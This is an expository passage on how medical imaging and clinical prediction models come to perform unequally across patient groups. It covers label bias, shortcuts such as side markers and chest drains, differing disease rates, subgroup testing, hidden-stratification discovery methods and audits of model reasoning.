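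The damage also depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately relabelled some sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination of dataset and patient trait, they trained ten models on the false labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on the original labels. The false labels did no significant damage where a model's AUROC for identifying the group from the image was below 0.9. In those cases, false labels were a small share of the total, and the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Where the groups were easier to distinguish, performance fell more for the mislabelled group. In a similar simulation with mammograms, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup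 size and separability* (2025) found that the effect on each group also depended on whether the researchers chose the decision threshold using correctly labelled data.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut, such as the emergency department's marker, causes a gap between groups when its link with the disease is stronger in one group than in another. Suppose that 80% of younger patients with pneumonia come through the emergency department, but only 30% of older ones do, because care homes send the rest straight to a ward. A model that flagged pneumonia whenever it detected the marker would catch 80% of cases in younger patients and 30% in older ones. This gap would arise even if both groups had equally clear images and correct labels.

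A model can use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models to detect disease on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. They then froze the part of each network that extracts features from the image and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's age, sex and race from those features. The features contained much information about all three, though the models had not been trained to extract it. Models that encoded more of this information also tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For age, the correlation between the two was 0.82 among models that predict whether an X-ray is free of disease.

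Yang and colleagues point out that a model can encode a trait without using it to predict disease, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the models took a shortcut. Their second experiment is stronger evidence of one. In ordinary models for cardiomegaly, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Training methods that remove information about age from the features, or that give more weight to the group with the worst results, could close this gap with little loss of AUROC. But not every use of a trait is a shortcut. Sex is a real cause of differences in breast cancer risk, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate.

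### Different disease rates

Predictions can be less reliable for one group even if sensitivity and specificity are the same for all. Suppose both are 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients, and that 20% of the first group and 2% of the second have the disease. On average, 180 of the 260 positive predictions in the first group would be correct (69%), compared with 18 of 116 in the second (16%).

| | Disease rate 20% | Disease rate 2% |
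| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

The model is correct for 90% of patients in each group, so its accuracy does not differ between them. A developer could calibrate the scores in each group, but the error rates would then differ. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) cites a proof that no model can be calibrated in every group and also have equal rates of false alarms and missed cases, unless the groups have equal disease rates or the predictions are perfect.

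Disease rates differ between groups in real data. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that 18.3% of Black patients in CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays from Stanford, have cardiomegaly, compared with 11.5% of White patients and 12.9% of Asian patients. Bissoto and colleagues used an extended version of the same collection. Their model had almost the same AUROC for Black and White patients (0.86 and 0.85), but it detected 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in White patients, and it raised false alarms for 11% and 6% of those without the condition. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group but tended to give Black patients higher scores. A higher disease rate could produce this pattern, though these figures don't show that it did.

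### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues provide a way to divide a gap between groups into parts that call for different remedies. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias, here a statistical term and not a synonym for prejudice, is the error that arises when the majority vote of all these models differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that arises when single models differ from the majority vote. (For yes-or-no predictions, differing from the vote counts as a reduction in error where the vote itself differs from the best prediction.) For groups 0 and 1:

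error₀ = N₀ + B₀ + V₀

error₁ = N₁ + B₁ + V₁

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

In the example at the start of this section, the model is wrong about 8% of the large group and 38% of the small one. The errors might divide like this:

| Source of error | Large group | Small group | Remedy for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 5 | 15 | Measure something more about each patient |
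| Bias | 1 | 8 | Use a more flexible type of model |
| Variance | 2 | 15 | Collect more training examples |
| Total | 8 | 38 | |

Unlimited training data would eliminate the variance and reduce the gap from 30 points to 17. A model flexible enough to fit both groups would reduce it to 10. Chen and colleagues prove that removing the remaining 10 points requires either measuring something new or adding bias or variance. Adding bias or variance usually means making predictions worse for the group that now gets better ones, which is hard to justify in medicine.

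Noise and bias are difficult to estimate directly, but researchers can train a model on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues fitted these curves for a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a different share of high earners among women than among men, and increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut that gap by 40%. From the curves, they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain however much data they collected. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men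 than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

The second case shows that the largest group does not always get the most accurate predictions. A model predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, although 71% were white. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital could start by collecting more data on those patients.

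The method assumes the labels are correct. If Chen and colleagues had applied it to the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, they would have found hardly any accuracy gap to break down. The method also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, so it can't predict what will happen at a hospital where a shortcut the model relies on no longer works.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

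Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started a dispute about which of these causes matters most with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained neural networks on three public collections totalling about 700,000 X-rays, and defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whose X-rays the model labels "no finding", meaning no disease. In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In a collection from a government research hospital, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the sample of patients over 80 was very small.

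Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random error could not explain the pattern. Random error would have increased both missed disease and false alarms, but the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. They suggested that doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, and that the models amplified errors in the doctors' records.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, replied that different rates of disease could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. When groups with different rates of disease share one threshold, the model will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms in the healthier group. The argument against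 random error is therefore sound, but the pattern could come from either copied underdiagnosis or a badly placed threshold.

They also objected that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. Suppose doctors missed disease in 20 of 100 sick young women and recorded them as healthy. A model that repeated all 20 mistakes would match the records and appear faultless, while a model that detected the disease in all 20 women would appear to have raised 20 false alarms. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) also argued that researchers should account for other differences between the groups before attributing a gap to race or sex. According to The Pathologist, the original authors replied and accepted several points.

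The disagreement is partly about priorities. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues hold that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if disease rates differ, because a sick patient whom the model labels healthy is harmed whatever caused the error. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause, though they don't claim that the models are fair. A developer can correct for different disease rates by moving thresholds or reweighting the training data, but if the labels are wrong, experts may have to relabel the images.

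Lotfinia and colleagues have since separated some of the causes. If a model has the same AUROC in two groups but different error rates, it ranks patients equally well in both, but the shared threshold falls at a different point in each group's range of scores. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and nine image-reading networks. When they pooled data from all the hospitals, a model for pneumothorax raised false alarms for 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. But every Hispanic patient came from Boston and most Asian patients came from Stanford, so this was partly a comparison of hospitals.

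Within each hospital, none of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC between race groups. But false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford, with medians of 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. This gap was still significant for 88 models when the researchers compared only patients of similar age, at the same hospital, with the same type of X-ray. It also appeared in networks first trained on equal numbers of images from each race group, which suggests that a shortage of examples from some groups was not the main cause.

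This is good evidence that much of the race gap in false alarms comes from where the threshold is set, but the test could miss modest differences in how well the models rank patients of each race. In Boston, the AUROCs of the best and worst groups typically had to differ by about 0.08 to count as significant, even before correcting for the number of models. Within hospitals, however, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

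Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued against setting a separate threshold for each group. They reasoned that small groups have too few patients to set one accurately, each additional trait multiplies the number of thresholds, and racial categories have unclear boundaries.

None of this shows whether the labels are right. *From Detection to Mitigation* found that radiologists disagreed about labels at similar rates across most groups, and concluded that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps. But radiologists who all tend to miss the same disease in the same group would agree, so agreement is weak evidence against the kind of error Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected.

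### Gaps that appear at a new hospital

A model with no gap between groups at the hospital where it was trained can have one elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained a model on the Stanford X-rays to identify images without disease. At Stanford, its underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston X-rays, the rate was 0.8 points higher than at Stanford for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which left the women's rate 3.2 points above the men's.

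In a comparison of many models across 16 combinations of disease label and patient trait, those with a higher AUROC on data from their training source consistently had a higher AUROC on data from other sources. But in five of the 16 combinations, models with smaller gaps between groups on the training source tended to have larger gaps on other sources, and in three more the correlation between the two gaps was positive but weak. Even if a developer shows that a model has equal error rates across groups, a hospital therefore can't assume the same will be true for its own patients.

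One explanation for accuracy gaps between groups is that models rely on shortcuts. A training method can balance the errors a shortcut causes at one hospital, but the balance depends on how the shortcut relates to the disease there. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that, on average, models whose features contained the least information about patients' traits had smaller gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for their small gaps at the original hospital. Removing this information doesn't fully solve the problem, because image quality, disease rates and labelling practices also differ between hospitals. In addition, among models that predict "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

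### What an explanation could reveal

Explanations are better suited to revealing shortcuts than the other causes above. A faithful heat map can show that a model relies on a marker or a chest tube, and auditors have found shortcuts this way. Heat maps work less well when the shortcut is the patient's race. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection and Classification*, a review, describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which networks identified patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks used every region of the image, and succeeded even when images were so degraded that experts could not recognise them as medical. If a pneumonia model relied on such a signal, its heat map might cover the lungs and look normal.

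Comparing explanations across groups can still suggest why accuracy differs. *From Detection to Mitigation* found, using SHAP scores, that a model relied on different features in different groups. But a disease may look different in young and old patients, so relying on different features isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore also measured whether performance differed between groups.

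A heat map doesn't show how many similar patients the model trained on. An explanation that shows the radiologist similar past cases might give a hint. If the closest matches for a child's X-ray all come from adults, the radiologist has reason to doubt the prediction. No explanation can show information that nobody recorded, but a list of the model's inputs may help a clinician notice what is missing. Radiologists often don't need an explanation to see that an image is blurred.

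Explanations are a poor guide to faulty labels. A faithful explanation of the cost model would correctly show why the model predicted that a patient's care would be expensive. A doctor who saw that past spending drove the score might ask whether spending was a good measure of need, but only someone with separate data on patients' health could answer. Explanations don't help when disease rates differ between groups. Two patients from the groups in the table above could have identical X-rays, scores and heat maps, yet the alarm would have a 69% chance of being right for one and 16% for the other.

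## Tests by group: finding where a model fails

A hospital can find many accuracy gaps without using the model's explanations, by measuring the model's errors separately for each group of patients. It usually splits its test patients by a recorded trait, such as sex, age band or type of scanner, computes sensitivity, specificity and AUROC for each group, and compares each group with all the other patients.

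*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that testing by group is possible only if someone recorded the traits that define the groups. Often nobody did, or nobody published the results. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age subgroups.

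### Small samples

Suppose the model is right about 40 of the 50 patients in a group, an accuracy of 80%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n patients is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.11

The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

Sensitivity is even less certain, because it is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If 10 of the 50 have pneumonia and the model detects eight, sensitivity is also 80%, but the margin is 25 points. The formula also fails in groups this small. If the model detected all ten, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though ten patients are too few to show that the model is perfect. Wilson's interval, which Bissoto and colleagues use, gives a more sensible range of 72% to 100%. In simulations, *A statistical framework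 for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that intervals from the simple formula were badly off in very small groups and came closer to their stated reliability at about 200 patients. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that reliable intervals can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the measure of performance.

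Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty in a gap by redrawing patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputing the gap each time. *One Size Fits None* (2025) did this 1,000 times for a model that predicts death and found that results for many of the smaller groups varied widely.

Finding a modest gap between two groups takes even more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 85%, a hospital would need about 900 patients with the disease in each group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing procedure on simulated patients, so they knew where the gaps were. Whether a gap reached statistical significance depended less on its absolute size than on how it compared with the smallest gap the test could detect in that group. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no gap because none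 exists, because the auditors looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that its output looks the same in all three cases. A hospital that reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report how large a difference it could have missed.

### Many comparisons and overlapping traits

If a hospital tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, when the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the accepted risk in each group to 0.25%. This makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups.

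Combining traits makes both problems worse. Two sexes, five age bands, four race categories and two types of X-ray machine make 80 groups. A test set of 1,000 patients would average about 12 per group.

Testing one trait at a time avoids this but can mislead, because traits overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined mammography models while accounting for the overlap between race, age, breast density and the findings in the image. Distorted breast tissue still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, though density did affect false alarms.

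Someone also has to choose which traits to test. For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed three data scientists who regularly analyse subgroups. One had worked with medical records containing thousands of diagnosis codes and tested the codes that earlier research had linked to disparities. This is a reasonable way to check for known problems, but it will not find new ones.

### Hidden subgroups

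A hidden subgroup is a set of cases on which a model performs differently but which no recorded label identifies. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for detecting pneumothorax that had an AUROC of 0.87 on a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

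Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected how well the model did on treated patients. But the untreated patients are the ones who need a diagnosis, and a hospital that bought the model because of its overall AUROC would have been misled about how well it worked for them.

Reading through a model's errors works only if the reader notices the pattern. Another approach is to define finer categories in advance and label the test images with them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. The model detected 98% of all fractures, but only 90% of subtle ones and 91% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. This approach takes a lot of expert time, and it can't reveal failures in a category that the expert left out.

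Software can search for groups instead. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the features the network had extracted from them. Drains were visible in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. The technique failed on X-rays of limbs. The model recognised metal implants (AUROC 0.98) much better than worn joints (0.76), but implants were about as common in the cluster with many errors as in the one with few.

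### How a discovery method works

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, which simplifies a tool called Domino and has five steps.

1. A separate, general-purpose image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, z, so that images which look alike get similar lists. The researchers also record the prediction ŷ of the model under test.
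2. Software sorts the images into a fixed number of clusters, so that the images in each have similar lists and similar predictions.
3. The researchers measure accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in each cluster and compare it with all other images.
4. They look for recorded traits that are unusually common or rare in each cluster, which may suggest what its members share.
5. They confirm the gap on images that played no part in forming the clusters.

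In the second step, the software treats each image as a draw from one of the clusters, and picks the clusters that make the whole collection most probable. For one image, it calculates:

Σⱼ P(cluster j) × P(z | cluster j) × P(ŷ | cluster j)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the predictions count compared with the appearance of the image. A larger γ produces wider performance gaps between clusters, but if it is too large, the images in a cluster have nothing in common except their predictions. The researchers chose a value just below that point. They also left out the correct diagnoses, which the original Domino uses, so that the software can assign new patients to clusters before their diagnosis is known.

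The last step is necessary because a search for groups where the model does badly will find some by chance. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, and someone splits 1,000 patients at random into 50 groups of 20. The model's accuracy in the worst group will probably be 75% or lower. On new patients, it would return to about 90%.

### Discovered groups in 223,228 chest X-rays

In a later study, Bissoto and colleagues applied the method to the enlarged-heart model described above. They used 178,684 of the 223,228 images to train the model and 22,263 to form 15 clusters, then measured performance on the remaining 22,281. For comparison, they also split the same test images by recorded traits such as sex, age, race, body mass index and the direction of the beam.

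| | 15 discovered groups | Groups by recorded trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from the rest | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

The discovered groups had wider gaps on every measure, but much of the accuracy gap could come from differences in how common an enlarged heart was. Across all test images, the model's sensitivity was 47% and its specificity 94%. If both were the same in every group, accuracy would still be 90% in a group where 8% of images show an enlarged heart and 65% in one where 61% do. This is close to the range Bissoto and colleagues found.

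They acknowledge this, but reply that sensitivity and AUROC, which don't depend directly on how common the condition is, also varied. The reply is weaker than it looks because the method uses the model's own predictions to form the groups. If someone sorted patients purely by whether the model raised an alarm, sensitivity would be 100% in one group and 0% in the other, whatever the patients were like. Similarly, in the group with the lowest accuracy, the model raised an alarm for 98% of the images with an enlarged heart and 98% of those without, so its accuracy was about equal to the share of images with the condition. Because the group consists mainly of the model's alarms, its accuracy of 0.61 mostly measures how often those alarms are right.

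The three groups with accuracy below 0.80 all had unusually many positive predictions. Accuracy in the other 12 ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than across groups defined by recorded traits. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can isolate images on which the model does badly, but weaker evidence that those images share some overlooked medical or technical feature.

The groups matched how the image was taken more closely than they matched patients' demographics. Front and side views almost always fell into different groups, as did images with the beam entering through the chest and those with it entering through the back. The groups were also associated with support devices such as tubes. Sex had a mild association with five groups, and only one ethnic category had a significant association with any. Demographic gaps may still matter, because the method groups images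 that a general-purpose image model represents as similar, and a side view looks very different from a front view. When the researchers switched to an image model trained on biomedical pictures and text, four groups were associated with lung disease, where none had been before. The switch also produced a group of older patients in which the model being tested detected only 17% of enlarged hearts.

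Some groups could not be named from the recorded traits. One had no strong association with any recorded trait, and two others had similar profiles even though sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists examine the images in such groups for an unrecorded feature they share. Even if the specialists find none, the software can assign a new patient to the group and warn the radiologist that the model has done badly on similar images. For example, the model missed about 90% of enlarged hearts in a group with many heavy men, so a negative prediction there offers little reassurance. Such warnings could, in theory, help an expert decide when to override the model.

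The researchers also tested the method on faults they had planted. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, each on 80% of the images with the condition and 20% of those without, and trained a new model on these images. The method separated all four combinations of marks without information about either mark. An analysis based only on the lines missed the larger gaps that the tag caused. Both marks were conspicuous, though, and a real fault may be much harder to see.

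Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that clustering on learned features can miss some faults, because networks learn to ignore variation in sharpness and noise that may still cause errors. All three work at AZmed, the maker of AZchest. They use a Fourier transform to measure how much of each X-ray's signal lies at each level of detail, from coarse to fine, and group the images accordingly. AUROC varied consistently more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and shares of sick patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. Matching the random groups in this way rules out group size and disease rates as the explanation, which a comparison with recorded traits does not.

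### Searching tables of patient data

When the data are a table, software can describe each group in words from the start, for example "women in rural housing". The difficulty is the number of possible descriptions. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, search through combinations of up to four conditions and rank each group by a score:

score = size^α × balance^β × (overall AUROC − group AUROC)

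Balance is the number of people in the group's rarer class divided by the number in its more common class. With α and β at zero, the search looks for the lowest AUROC. Raising them favours larger groups with a more even mix of positive and negative cases. The full method also penalises a group that adds little to a broader one, such as "women in rural housing under 40" when the model already does badly on "women in rural housing". The software calculates the highest score that any narrower version of a group could reach, and skips all the narrower versions if that score is too low. In one search this cut the time from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

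Siegl and colleagues divide the data into four parts, for training the model, searching for groups, testing their significance and measuring the final results. To test a group, they draw 1,000 random sets of people with the same size and mix of classes, and count the sets on which the model performs at least as badly. They then correct for the number of groups tested.

These precautions made a large difference. On census data for 48,842 people, a search for the lowest AUROC returned five groups averaging 27 people, and none passed the test. The full method's top five groups averaged 6,492 people, and 77 of the 100 groups it first proposed passed. On a data set of only 690 people, none of the method's 41 proposed groups passed. A small hospital might also find no groups that pass, even if its model had real faults.

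The researchers also planted a fault by reversing the model's scores for 54 people. The full method ranked groups that closely matched these people at the top of its list, while the basic search missed them. But the full method found the planted group only when it measured performance with AUROC, and failed with two other measures.

### Whether people can use what the tools find

A cluster of images is useful for most purposes only if someone can say what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The sets came from Domino, from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or from a random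 selection of the model's errors.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. 73% of descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

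A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools select errors. If a model misses 20 of 200 photographs of giraffes near trees, a tool may group those 20 together. The user would see that they all show giraffes near trees and conclude that trees cause the errors, although the model gets 90% of such photographs right.

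Users also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from the two tools. Radiologists looking at X-rays know what to look for, but the differences are subtler, so they might agree more or less often than the students did. Either way, whoever names a group needs to collect new cases that fit the name and test the model on them. For the drains, this would mean gathering untreated pneumothorax cases from another period or hospital, including those the model got right.

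### Answering only the confident cases

A hospital might try to avoid a model's weak spots by using only its confident predictions and leaving the other cases to a radiologist. This deferral usually raises average accuracy, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model has learned to treat a chest drain as the main sign of pneumothorax, and the hospital tests it on 200 patients who have the condition.

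| | With a drain | Without a drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 80 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Unsure and right | 10 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy on all cases | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on confident cases | 100% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises from 75% to 79%, but accuracy for patients without a drain falls from 60% to 50%. Many of these patients get wrong predictions with high confidence because the model detects no drain. A confidence threshold misses these errors because it removes only low-confidence predictions.

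Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in five data sets of photographs, text and chest X-rays, all of which contain known shortcuts. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they raised the threshold until the model answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. In the X-ray task, which was to detect fluid around the lung and had support devices as the shortcut, the worst group's accuracy rose a little and then fell.

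To explain these results, they define the margin of a prediction as its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the accuracy on answered cases is:

accuracy(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising τ increases accuracy in groups where the model was initially right more than half the time and decreases it in groups where the model was initially right less than half the time. Most models are right about most patients, so average accuracy rises and can hide the decline in a small group.

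A hospital that uses a threshold therefore needs to measure, for each group, the share of cases the model answers and its accuracy on those cases. Jones and colleagues also trained models to minimise the error of the worst group, which made accuracy more equal across groups before any threshold applied. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in every group. But this method needs a group label for every training example, so a developer can't use it directly for a subgroup that nobody has identified.

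## Audits of a model's reasoning

Accuracy tests by group compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can't reveal a fault that makes the predictions match those records better. An audit of the model's reasoning can reveal such a fault, because investigators use explanations to find out what the model relies on and then judge whether that reliance is appropriate.

### Asthma and pneumonia

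In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model, made of if-then rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

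No test on those records would have exposed the fault, because other asthma patients from the same hospitals had received the same care, and a prediction of low risk would have been accurate for them too. Correcting the rule would probably have lowered the model's score on such a test.

The explanation let anyone see that the rule was odd, but it did not show why the pattern existed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, describes how the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real and suggested the reason for it.

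The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. Nobody could read the networks, but the team assumed they had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk. The team knew several ways to fix that, but rejected the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

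Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a model that was both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the probability of death, and each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, such as risk plotted against age. A rise of one point on a curve multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. On 14,199 patients, this model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Random forests combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

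The new model also scored asthma as lowering risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which had gone unnoticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But it is hard to tell from the records how far to raise it, because few asthma patients in them went without intensive care.

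Whether a term needs repair depends on how people will use the model. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose a patient's care.

### Side markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. They built their own dataset in the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a US government research hospital. Any consistent difference between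 the sources, even one unrelated to the disease, would separate the two classes perfectly.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the main model had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. It lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A model trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the main model's dataset, even though its positive and negative training images came from the same region.

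The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside data. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in how the two datasets defined a case was not the main cause.

The drop in AUROC showed that the models relied on something that did not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers made heat maps to find out what it was. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows from published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

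They also trained a separate network to turn images negative for COVID-19 into positive ones and back. The network altered the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders too. Because it learned from the images and not from the COVID-19 model, its changes show which features a model could use. When the researchers gave the altered images to the COVID-19 model, the model reliably switched its prediction, which suggests that the changes included most of the features it did use.

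The most direct test exchanged the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.9% to 98.8%. For comparison, the researchers exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's probability by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's by more. DeGrave repeated the exchange on a random sample of X-rays and found that the models relied on the markers throughout the dataset.

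The fall in AUROC on outside data is the strongest evidence that the models would fail elsewhere, and it could be detected without explanations. The explanations suggested causes, and exchanging the markers confirmed one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. The heat maps alone would have been ambiguous because they highlighted both lungs and markers. Several developers of earlier COVID-19 models had published heat maps, usually for one to three images, and noted no shortcuts.

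Testing on outside data can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In both datasets, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19, and networks could identify a patient's sex from the X-ray. A model that used sex as a shortcut would keep the accuracy it gained that way when tested on the Valencia data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they showed only that the models could have used sex and did not measure how much the models relied on it.

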